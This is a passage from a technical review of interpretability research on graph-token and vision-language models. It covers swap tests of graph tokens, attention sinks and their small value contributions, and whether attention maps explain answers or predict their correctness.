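The averages cover different datasets, so their levels can't be compared, but the results on PubMed, which all four share, follow the same pattern. GraphGPT's answers hardly depend on which papers cite which, even though it attends to its graph tokens and had the lowest MDI of the models Wu and colleagues compared.

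LLaGA's smaller fall, compared with the graph neural network, is harder to interpret. In their benchmark, Zhang and Sun choose which links to change by attacking a conventional graph network, then apply the same changes to the language model, because attacking the language model directly would take a lot of computation. If the GTEval attack worked this way too, it was designed to fool the graph neural network and may have been less suited to LLaGA.

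The attack changes the links but not the papers. A graph token also carries information from text, and much of that survives. In LLaGA, the first graph token comes from the centre paper's own text, whatever the paper is linked to. Chen and colleagues describe how the numbers that mark a place in the tree are the same for every graph with the same template. The attack can change which neighbours fill the later places, but it can't remove the centre paper.

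GraphGPT's graph tokens also carry text, because Tang, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained the graph encoder to make a paper's graph vector match the vector of its own text. GraphGPT could therefore rely on its graph tokens for a second copy of the title and abstract and still be unaffected by rewiring. The attack shows that its answers hardly depend on the links, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the graph tokens.

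In Tang and colleagues' comparison, GraphGPT scored 62.58% on OGBN-Arxiv, while the same language model with text alone scored 49.62%. But the text-only model had no training on the task, and the comparison doesn't show where the gain came from. It could come from the links in the graph, from text encoded in the graph tokens, or from learned vectors that help with the task whatever the graph.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) changed 10% of the links after training. On PubMed, their stronger attack lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 90% to 73% and GraphPrompter's from 90% to 77%. GraphPrompter's prompt keeps the node's text intact, which may have limited the loss, but the model was still far more sensitive to the links than GraphGPT was in GTEval.

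Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the graph tokens contain information about links. They trained separate graph neural networks to predict missing links from the graph vectors before projection, the projected graph tokens, or random features. The projected tokens worked about as well as the vectors before projection, and both did better than random features. Since papers that cite each other tend to have similar texts, text information could account for much of this result. The result shows that the projector preserves information useful for predicting links, but not that the language model uses it.

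### Swapping the graph tokens

A stronger test would keep all the text in the prompt fixed and change only the graph tokens. For example, the model could get the text of paper A, about neural networks, first with A's graph tokens and then with those of paper B, about cryptography. If the answer changes from A's class to B's, the model is using information in the tokens. If it stays the same, the model isn't relying on what distinguishes A's tokens from B's, however much attention they receive.

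The swap may also confuse the model by presenting a text and a graph that don't match. That conflict alone could lower accuracy, so the count should separate answers that move to B's class from other errors. Swapping tokens between two papers of the same class would show how much the mismatch itself lowers accuracy. For LLaGA, A and B should also have similar numbers of blanks.

Two partial swaps can separate the effect of a node's text from the effect of its links. The first builds A's graph tokens from A's text and B's neighbours. The second builds them from B's text and A's neighbours. The prompt keeps A's text in both cases. If only the second swap changes GraphGPT's answers, the model is using its graph tokens as another source of text. Repeating both swaps under relabelling would show whether the model can apply information from the tokens to a new task or only repeat a class name from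 training.

LLaGA should respond strongly to a full swap under the original instruction, because its prompt has no other information about the paper. In an injection attack by Olatunji and colleagues, which is close to a partial swap, filling some of LLaGA's blanks with unrelated nodes lowered its accuracy on Cora from 89% to 42%. The effect on GraphGPT and TEA-GLM is much harder to predict because they can use the text instead.

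### A swap test on G-Retriever

*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on G-Retriever, a model that answers questions about a graph from a single graph token and a written description of the same graph. The benchmarks were ExplaGraphs (whether one statement supports or counters another), SceneGraphs (objects and their relations) and WebQSP (facts from a knowledge graph). The table gives the scores in percent.

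| Benchmark | Original token | Token from another question | Constant token trained without a graph | Original token, written graph removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 84.30 | 85.56 | 66.43 |
| SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 80.15 | 81.40 | 30.20 |
| WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.41 | 71.25 | 41.34 |

Swapping the token barely changed performance, and a constant token that had never carried any graph information worked just as well. Replacing the token with zeros, however, lowered performance by 60 to 82 points. The model needed a learned vector in that position, but the vector didn't have to describe the graph. A test that only removed or zeroed the token would have made the graph information look essential.

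In these three models, the tokens were almost the same for every graph, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993 or more. Di Francesco and colleagues call this token collapse. They also found it in three later graph-token methods, but didn't test LLaGA or GraphGPT. LLaGA's tokens can't have collapsed in this way, because LLaGA classifies the papers in Cora with 87% accuracy and the tokens are its only source of information about each paper.

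Their controls would be useful for a swap test on GraphGPT. When they ran the same WebQSP model twice on the same inputs, 63% of the generated texts changed and the score moved by 1.04 points. They therefore counted an effect on the answers only if it was statistically significant and larger than 2 points. They also measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, which can reveal effects too small to change the answer.

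They also found that a swap can change answers without showing that the model uses the graph. In one variant for SceneGraphs, the graph encoder received the question but no information about the objects. Swapping in another question's token lowered accuracy by 9.60 points. Recomputing the token from another graph while keeping the original question changed accuracy by only 0.35 points. The token carried information about the question, so swapping the whole token would have wrongly suggested that the model relied on the graph.

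### Choosing a dataset for the test

Training gives a model little reason to use graph tokens when the text already answers the question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning*, analyse this with conditional mutual information, which measures how much the graph tokens $G$ add about the next word $x$ once the text $T$ is known:

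$$I(x;G\mid T) = H(x\mid T) - H(x\mid G,T)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They split this quantity into several terms and argue that training on text answers neglects the term for alignment between graph and text, which biases the model towards text. The split alone doesn't show that, because by their own derivation a lower training loss increases the whole quantity. The equation suggests a simpler reason, which is that the graph tokens can't remove more uncertainty than the text leaves, $H(x\mid T)$. If a paper's title and abstract almost determine its class, $H(x\mid T)$ is close to zero.

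The effect of a swap may therefore depend on the dataset, even with the same model design. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar et al., 2025) compares trained graph-token models with a language model that received the node's text and a learned prompt vector but no graph. With Llama3-8B, the text-only model scored 76.0% on OGBN-Arxiv, against 73.1% for the graph-token model TEA-GLM. On Cora, it scored 28.7%, against 82.3%. A swap might therefore have little effect on OGBN-Arxiv and a large effect on Cora.

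Cora's texts can still be informative despite the low text-only score. In GTEval, GPT-3.5 classified 67% of Cora papers correctly from their text, without training on the task. The text-only baseline for a swap test should therefore use the same language model and text as the test, with comparable training.

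## Tokens that receive high attention and contribute little

An attention head's weights add up to 1 at every query position, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to that head. For example, a head that transfers colours has no colour to transfer when the model is about to produce "the", but the softmax still distributes its full weight over the tokens. In trained models, most of that weight commonly goes to attention sinks. These tokens usually have value vectors close to zero, so the head's output is also close to zero.

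Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to a sink with the value vector (0.1, 0), 0.1 to a banana patch with the value vector (0, 3), and 0.3 to other tokens. The sink adds (0.06, 0) and the patch adds (0, 0.3), so the sink has six times the patch's weight but contributes a fifth as much. The sink also reduces the patch's contribution. Without the sink, the patch's weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 and its contribution from 0.3 to 0.75, even though its score before the softmax would be the same.

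Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in text models in 2023. These sinks are usually the first token, punctuation and line breaks. In 2024, Sun and colleagues linked sinks to "massive activations", extremely large numbers at a few fixed places in the hidden state. Gu and colleagues then found that a sink's key attracts almost any query, but its value vector is near zero. Darcet and colleagues found similar tokens in image encoders, mostly on background patches.

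### Weighting attention by the value vector

A measure that goes back to Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

In the example, this gives 0.06 for the sink and 0.3 for the patch, which is the right order.

The measure ignores direction, so it also counts contributions that cancel out. It covers only one layer, so it can't show whether what a token adds affects later layers.

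*VisiPruner* takes some account of direction. For each image token, it deletes that token's term from the attention output at the last prompt position, leaves the other weights alone, and measures the cosine similarity and distance between the outputs with and without the term. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping about ten image tokens chosen this way gave a score of 31.9 on MM-Vet, a benchmark with long answers. Keeping the ten tokens with the most attention from the last position gave 25.4. The gap on GQA, a set of short questions about photographs, was only one point (61.3 against 60.3). Part of the advantage may come from the choice of layer, because *VisiPruner* picks the layer separately for each prompt, while the attention-based version always used layer 16.

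### Image tokens that behave like the first token

Kang and colleagues noticed that certain image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B get high attention weights whichever word the attention comes from, such as "knife" or "cup". The hidden states of these patches have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The first token of the sequence has them in the same dimensions, and so does LLaMA-2, the text model on which LLaVA-1.5 is based. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the dimensions are 458 and 2570, which also match those of its base model.

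This gives a way to identify sinks without looking at attention. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ numbers and a set of sink dimensions $\mathcal{D}$, Kang and colleagues calculate

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and call the token a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. At least one of the chosen numbers must therefore be 20 times as large as the root mean square of the whole vector. On 100 questions, the image tokens with high attention separated clearly into a group with high values of $\phi$ and a group with low ones.

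Most sinks lie in the background, as do most image tokens overall. On one set of labelled photographs, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, against 82.9% of all image tokens. On another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

To test whether the sinks matter, Kang and colleagues stopped all text positions from attending to them and ran the model on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects. Accuracy hardly changed. Masking the same number of random image tokens lowered accuracy substantially, even though random tokens usually get much less attention. The sinks' average contribution, measured as attention weight times value norm, was also well below that of image tokens in general.

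The random control has some problems. The researchers drew new random tokens at every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same from layer to layer. The drop is also surprisingly large if only a handful of tokens were masked, as in their example of eight. When *VisiPruner* kept only the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in the middle layers of two LLaVA-1.5 models, the average score fell only from 72.6 to 71.3, so most image tokens there are dispensable. The finding that masking the sinks is harmless is better supported, because other studies found it too.

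Kang and colleagues concluded that the attention weight on sinks is surplus and could be used for the rest of the image. They moved 60% of it to other image tokens, but only in heads that already placed at least a fifth of their attention on the image, and most of that on tokens other than sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE. When they did the same in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. Many heads therefore need the weight to stay on sinks, because moving it to tokens with larger value vectors makes the head add material that it would normally leave out.

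### Where the weight goes when the sinks are removed

Removing image sinks does much less damage than redistributing their weight over the image, because the weight moves to other sinks. *VisiPruner* found that image sinks have much smaller value vectors than other image tokens, and then removed them from one example, where they had received 0.0534 of the attention. The weight on sinks in the system instructions rose by 0.0505, or 95% of that amount. A chart of attention would show the image's share falling by about five percentage points, although the model had lost almost no image information.

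The softmax helps explain why 95% of the removed weight went to the text sinks. If the other scores stay the same, a removed token's weight is redistributed to the remaining tokens in proportion to the weight they already have. Most of the removed weight must therefore have come from heads in which the text sinks already held most of the remaining weight.

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale, in ten models. They used large photographs with a box around the object in question, and counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times as much attention as the average image token. At the layer where their share was highest, these sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in seven models, and at most 12% in the other three.

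Massive activations, measured by the length of the hidden state, separated these sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in the Qwen3-based models but failed in two of the three Gemma 4 models. The direction of the key worked in all seven models. After subtracting the average image key, the researchers compared each token's key with that of the text sink, the text token with the most attention. The image sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key in four models, and partly in that direction in the Gemma 4 models.

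They then changed the keys to test whether this direction causes the high attention. In the four models without Gemma 4's design, giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share of the attention on the image from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%. Removing the direction from the sinks' keys moved the attention they received back to the text sink. In InternVL3.5-8B, the text sink's share of the question tokens' attention rose from 44% to 65%. Attention on the target object stayed about the same, 94% of the answers were unchanged, and accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. In the other three models, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

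The next table shows why the output changes so little. The third column compares the length of the sinks' summed contribution with the length of the layer's whole attention output. The last column compares the direction of that output with and without the sinks, where 1 means the direction is the same.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Sinks' contribution relative to output | Cosine similarity without sinks |
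|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 62% | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 80% | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first three models, the sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the typical image token's. They also point in roughly the same direction as the text sink's value vector, so the little they add is similar to what the text sink already adds.

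Gemma 4 is a clear exception. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the attention output in their layers. (A ratio above 1 means that other contributions partly cancel theirs.) Most of Gemma 4's layers attend only to a limited window of recent positions, and a long run of image tokens pushes the text sink outside that window. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fit in the window, the image's share of the attention in these layers fell from 60% to 14% in Gemma 4 12B. The smaller image also had fewer tokens and less detail, but the text before it went from receiving none of the attention to receiving 49%. High attention with little contribution is common but not universal, so the value vectors have to be checked in each model.

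Zhang and colleagues also tried moving the sinks' attention weight to the rest of the image, as Kang and colleagues had done. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention on the target object by up to 2.6 times but barely changed accuracy. The gains that Kang and colleagues found evidently don't extend to every model.

### When the image tokens only have to absorb weight

*VisiPruner* found that in LLaVA-1.5's early layers, image tokens as a whole can serve mainly as somewhere to put attention. Blocking all text positions from attending to the image in the first two layers lowered the 7B model's GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41. Keeping the total attention weight on the image but putting all of it on a single image token gave a score of 61.98, and the choice of token made little difference. This suggests that the drop did not come mainly from losing visual information.

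Models seem to need image tokens as sinks only in the first layer. Blocking the image there lowered the average over four benchmarks and two models from 72.6 to 65.2, while blocking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. In the later of these layers, tokens in the system instructions can absorb the attention weight instead. *VisiPruner* suggests that the first layer is different because image and text value vectors still differ greatly there. The single token still adds an image-type vector, so the result shows that the model doesn't need detailed visual content there, but it may still need whatever all image tokens have in common.

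The same test had a different outcome in layers 9 to 15. Blocking the image there lowered the GQA score to 51.73, and putting all the weight on one image token lowered it further, to 49.42. Masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in these layers reduced the score to 54.09, while masking the 10% with the least left it at 61.93. In the first two layers, masking the top 10% made no difference. A high weight is a much better sign of contribution in this model's middle layers than in its first ones, even though the middle layers contain sinks too.

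### Sinks that form in the image encoder

An image encoder such as CLIP produces vectors with very large norms for a few image patches, before the language model receives them. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, argue that these tokens, called encoder sinks, summarize the image and that the language model uses them.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a typical image has three to five sink tokens that form in the image encoder. While the model generated its answer, each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token and 1.27% for a sink formed in the language model. Encoder sinks have massive activations in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 of the language model's hidden state, whereas the sinks described by Kang and colleagues have them in dimensions 1415 and 2533. A study that identifies sinks only by dimensions 1415 and 2533 will therefore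 probably miss the encoder sinks.

Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on vectors from CLIP to find out what the encoder sinks contain. One version used the average of an image's sinks, and the other used the average of five random non-sink tokens.

| What the classifier had to identify | Sinks | Other tokens | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object | 86.5% | 51.2% | 10% |
| Brightness of the image | 65.3% | 36.1% | 25% |
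| Number of objects | 55.5% | 44.7% | 25% |
| Quarter of the image containing the object | 31.0% | 29.5% | 25% |

The sinks clearly contain information about the image, most of it general. The comparison somewhat favors them, because five random patches may all miss the object. An average over all the other tokens would be a stricter control.

Luo and colleagues also tested the language model on 600 questions, giving it either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. With the sinks alone, the model did well on questions about the overall content of simple images. It did better without the sinks on questions about details in complex images. The model can therefore use the sinks when it has nothing else, but when all the tokens are present, it could get the same information from the other image tokens.

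Fan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same model. They averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images and found that these averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images, so they called the tokens redundant placeholders. They report that the language model makes little use of them. The average benchmark score barely changed when they removed the encoder sinks (from 52.7 to 52.8), the sinks formed in the language model, or both.

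The two sets of findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Suppose each encoder sink has a part of length 100 that is the same for every image and, at right angles to it, a part of length 10 that depends on the image. If the image-dependent parts of two sinks are unrelated, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.99$$

A classifier can ignore what the vectors share and use the differences that remain, so it can still distinguish a cat from a person when the vectors are nearly identical. The removal test is also consistent with this. It shows only that the model can do without the sinks, possibly because other tokens carry the same information.

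The disagreement about attention is harder to resolve, but it may arise because the studies selected different tokens. Fan and colleagues looked for long vectors in CLIP's last layer, but LLaVA takes its image tokens from the second-to-last layer, and Luo and colleagues found that the sinks are less pronounced in the last layer.

The evidence is more consistent for sinks formed in the language model. Fan and colleagues found that these sinks take on almost the same direction as the first token after the second layer's feed-forward network. Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models share an image encoder but have different language models, so the encoder alone can't account for the sinks. However, this comparison provides little evidence about encoder sinks, because the ones Luo and colleagues describe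 receive seven times the attention of an ordinary token and would fall far short of the threshold of 100.

It is unclear whether the language model uses the encoder sinks when all the other image tokens are present. Replacing only these three to five tokens in a picture of a dog with those from a picture of a cat, and checking whether the answer changes, would test this more directly than removing them.

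### Layer-wise curves without the sinks

Sinks distort a chart of attention by depth most in the layers where they are strongest, and those layers differ between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found sinks from layer 2 to the last layer. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, they appear about halfway through the layers and continue until the second-to-last. At layer 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, sinks hold 66% of the attention on the image. Leaving them out of the image's total would therefore lower its share at that layer by about two thirds, but would change it little in most of the first half of the layers.

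Some studies set the first token's weight to zero, but this doesn't correct for image sinks, which still count as attention to the image. It doesn't always remove the text sink either. In InternVL3-8B, the text sink is a line break in the system instructions that receives 62% of the question tokens' attention.

Sinks can have an even larger effect on where attention seems to fall. The most attended image token was inside the target box for 80% of the photographs at Qwen3-VL-8B's best layer, but for none of them at layer 30. In the upper half of the layers, Zhang and colleagues' change to the keys raised the figure from 0% to 45%. The object gained no attention, but it ranked first more often because the sinks no longer outranked it. Sinks may therefore partly explain why *VIGOR* found that attention maps match the visual evidence poorly near the end of a model.

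Attention sinks could also explain some reports that late layers ignore the instruction. *SAGE* (2026) shows attention maps for three prompts. The middle layers respond to the prompt, but the early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions each time. Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt and found that the late-layer sinks were mostly the same, with an overlap of 0.73 to 0.92. Such stable sinks would make the maps look alike even if the remaining attention still changed with the question.

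Deleting the most attended image tokens is a poor way to clean up an attention chart, since some of them may be part of the object in question. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, 85% of the tokens above the threshold of 100 were inside the target box. Deleting every token above the threshold lowered the share of photographs in which the top token was on the target from 62% to 50%, while changing the keys left it at 61%. In the small Qwen3-VL-2B, however, changing the keys created a new sink in an early layer, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%.

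## Whether attention explains an answer or predicts that it is correct

People use attention maps to find which parts of the input led a model to its answer, and to judge whether that answer is likely to be right. A map can explain an answer without showing whether it is correct. Suppose a model is asked the colour of the bananas in an image and gives the colour of the bowl instead. A map with high weights on the bowl may explain the answer well, but only someone who can tell the bowl from the bananas will see that the answer is wrong.

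### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute about explanation began with small text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer weights the network's hidden states for each word, and the weighted sum goes straight to the output layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

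In the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which estimate how much a small change to a word would change the output. The other used the change in output when a word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation with attention was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leaving words out. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference, because its hidden state at a word such as "waste" may contain information from the whole review.

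Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The prediction often hardly changed, even when a few words had held most of the weight. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, moving the model's attention from "waste" to "was" left the score for positive sentiment at 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes. There, moving attention away from a few telltale words did change the prediction, probably because those words decide such cases.

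The shuffling and the search show that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so a map of high weights can't be the only possible explanation of that prediction. They don't show that the weights the model computed had no influence. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that gradients are not a ground truth for importance either.

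### What the learned weights are good for

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. An average film review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their weighted sum to a single number. With so many weights and one output, other combinations would be expected to give the same result, especially when the search starts afresh for each text. The alternative weights also came from outside the model, so no trained model had been shown to attend that way.

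They proposed four tests of their own. The first replaces learned attention with equal weights for all words. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting news articles. The news task barely needed attention, so it can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's answers.

The second test measures how much attention varies between models trained from different random starting points. Eight such models had similar attention weights on short film-review sentences, but their weights already differed a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

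In the third test, a simple network sees each word in isolation and has to weight the words in a prescribed way. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Long film reviews | Short film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

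The LSTM's attention weights helped a network that did not produce them, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. This result does not show which words the LSTM itself relied on.

The adversarial model in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On long film reviews, one such model kept an F1 score of 0.906, while its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. A trained model can therefore reach the same predictions with quite different attention, though the differences were smaller than those from the search on individual texts.

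Later work questioned how general this last test is. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversarial model must also copy the original's mistakes, which restricts the attention patterns it can learn. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the method to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Choosing among many answers may constrain the weights more than choosing between two.

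Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains an answer depends on the kind of explanation. Attention may well provide a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a person. But the existence of alternative attention weights is a serious problem if the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes the model's own computation.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

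The numbers from these classifiers don't apply to current models. The classifiers had one attention layer immediately before the output, while LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 such layers, with feed-forward networks between them. Changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the hidden states that later layers use to compute theirs.

The problem that different weights can give the same output does carry over, and there is a proof for transformers. Suppose a head's weighted sum covers three tokens whose vectors are just the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a sum of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that this happens whenever a sequence is long enough compared with the head's dimension, the number of values in its value vectors. For $n$ tokens and a head dimension of $d_v$, the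 number of independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output is at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers divided among 32 heads, so $d_v$ is 128. For a prompt of 650 tokens, the formula gives 521 directions. A 50-token text question alone would be too short for the proof to apply, but the 576 image tokens make every prompt long enough.

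Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because the model has to produce its weights from queries and keys. With the keys fixed, a query of 128 numbers can produce only a 128-dimensional family of weight patterns, while the alternatives form a 521-dimensional family. These dimensions add up to 649, the dimension of the space of all possible patterns over 650 tokens. The two families therefore generally meet only at isolated points, so most of the alternatives probably could not be produced by any other query.

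Brunner and colleagues also propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that can't affect the head's output. In BERT, an older text transformer, effective attention differed more from the raw weights as texts got longer. The subtraction also removed a peak in the middle layers on the token that separates sentences, much as correcting for value vectors removes a sink. Some effective weights are negative, so they are hard to read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that avoids this problem. Both corrections concern only a head's output, so they can't show what later layers do with it.

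### Right region, wrong answer

For images, attention maps can be compared with the regions that people mark as holding the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* does this with VisualCoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the RAPT of image tokens rises with depth but stays below that of text tokens in every layer. In the paper's example images, the first layer spreads attention almost evenly over the picture, layers 6 to 11 give it little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrate attention on small regions that match the boxes.

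The study measures the match with an AUROC for each layer, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patch inside the box gets more attention than a randomly chosen patch outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 100 questions about text in photographs, the average over all layers was 0.84 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.65 for Gemma-3-4B. In the best tenth of the layers, it was 0.92 for LLaVA and 0.80 for Gemma. LLaVA's best layers were 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32, which are closer to the middle than the paper's term "deep layers" suggests.

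The deeper layers also favoured the marked evidence when the model's answer was wrong, a pattern the study calls "seeing but not believing". In one example, a model attended to the right place but added "nano receiver" to the brand name "Logitech", probably because the two often appear together in text.

The word "seeing" may overstate what high attention shows. A model can find the line on a receipt that holds the total without being able to read the digits, either because the image encoder lost them or because the projected vectors don't represent them clearly. Attention to the right patches could be just as high in that case as when the model read the total correctly but then didn't use it.

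The study tries to make models use the evidence by highlighting it. The model first processes the picture and question once. The method averages the attention maps from the best tenth of the layers, replaces isolated patches that have more than ten times the attention of any neighbour, and blurs the result. It then darkens the parts of the picture with low attention and asks the question again. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four benchmarks of documents, receipts, infographics and photographs containing text:

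| Model | Source of the attention map | Original picture | Highlighted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same model | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Same model | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Same model | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Same model | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
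| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

The average gain is 5.7 points. For half the models, however, extracting attention took too much memory, so the researchers used maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, came from this stronger model's maps, so it is not evidence that LLaVA-NeXT had located the relevant part of the image itself. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average.

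The highlighted picture also came with a new instruction to use only words from the picture, which could by itself produce more exact matches. A different instruction, to focus on the visual evidence, changed the scores by less than a point. That makes a large prompt effect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The comparison also has no control with randomly placed highlights. The closest is a baseline that takes its map from the last layer. In Gemma-3-27B, these maps matched the evidence only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58), yet highlighting with them raised the score by 4.1 points. The much better maps (AUROC 0.81) raised it by 6.0. Some of the gain may therefore come from something other than highlighting the right place. Still, the better maps gave larger gains in all eight models, which suggests that location also matters.

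### Sharp attention and correct answers

If attention often falls on the right region when the answer is wrong, it should be a poor predictor of correctness. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the related idea that sharply focused attention goes with correct answers, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention on each patch over heads and answer tokens, then measured its entropy and counted the separate areas of the picture where it was concentrated.

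Neither measure was related to correctness. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation was 0.001 for the number of areas and −0.012 for entropy, with 95% confidence intervals that stay within 0.05 of zero. About two thirds of these questions were about counting or spatial relations. Pooling different kinds of question could hide opposite trends, since "Is this a rainy day?" needs a look at the whole scene and "Is there a chair?" does not. But on POPE's questions about objects alone, the two measures together also did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 in the three models. (Here AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.)

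Entropy computed over patches can make attention to one large object look scattered. Attention spread evenly over a dog that covers 100 patches has an entropy of 4.6, which is above the 4.5 that Mann and colleagues call scattered. The count of areas avoids this problem but did no better. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) computes entropy over whole objects instead of over patches to detect when a model describes something that isn't there.

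Sinks are a further problem. Mann and colleagues found that attention in LLaVA sharpens abruptly at layer 2, which they interpret as the model selecting visual features early and then losing its connection to them. But the sinks in this model also begin at layer 2, so low entropy may often mean that a few background patches are absorbing attention weight, which would have little to do with the answer.

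To find out whether attention contains a less obvious signal, Mann and colleagues trained a neural network on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers to predict whether the model's answers were correct. On POPE, it reached an AUROC of 0.725. A linear classifier given one hidden state from the best layer reached 0.956.

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure all the information in attention. Averaging the attention maps over heads removed differences between heads, which Glazer and colleagues used to predict correct answers about audio. The network also had 18,432 inputs (32 layers of 576 patches), while the benchmark had only 1,000 questions, so overfitting may have lowered its score.

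The hidden-state result depends on the layer and the model. In LLaVA, a linear classifier on the last layer scored 0.620, lower than the attention network. The best layer gave 0.971 in Qwen2-VL but 0.738 in PaliGemma. *HALP* (2026) gives broader support for using hidden states from late in the prompt. It predicts hallucinations before the model generates a word, and in most of the models it tested, hidden states at the end of the question predicted them better than hidden states at image tokens or the image encoder's output.

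A hidden state has an advantage over an attention map because it contains what the heads and feed-forward networks have computed. In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, PaliGemma is asked whether a dog is wearing a collar. It attends to a single area on the dog and answers "no", although the dog is wearing one. The intermediate predictions, which an attention map could not show, favoured "yes" in the first ten layers, but "no" had overtaken it by layer 14.

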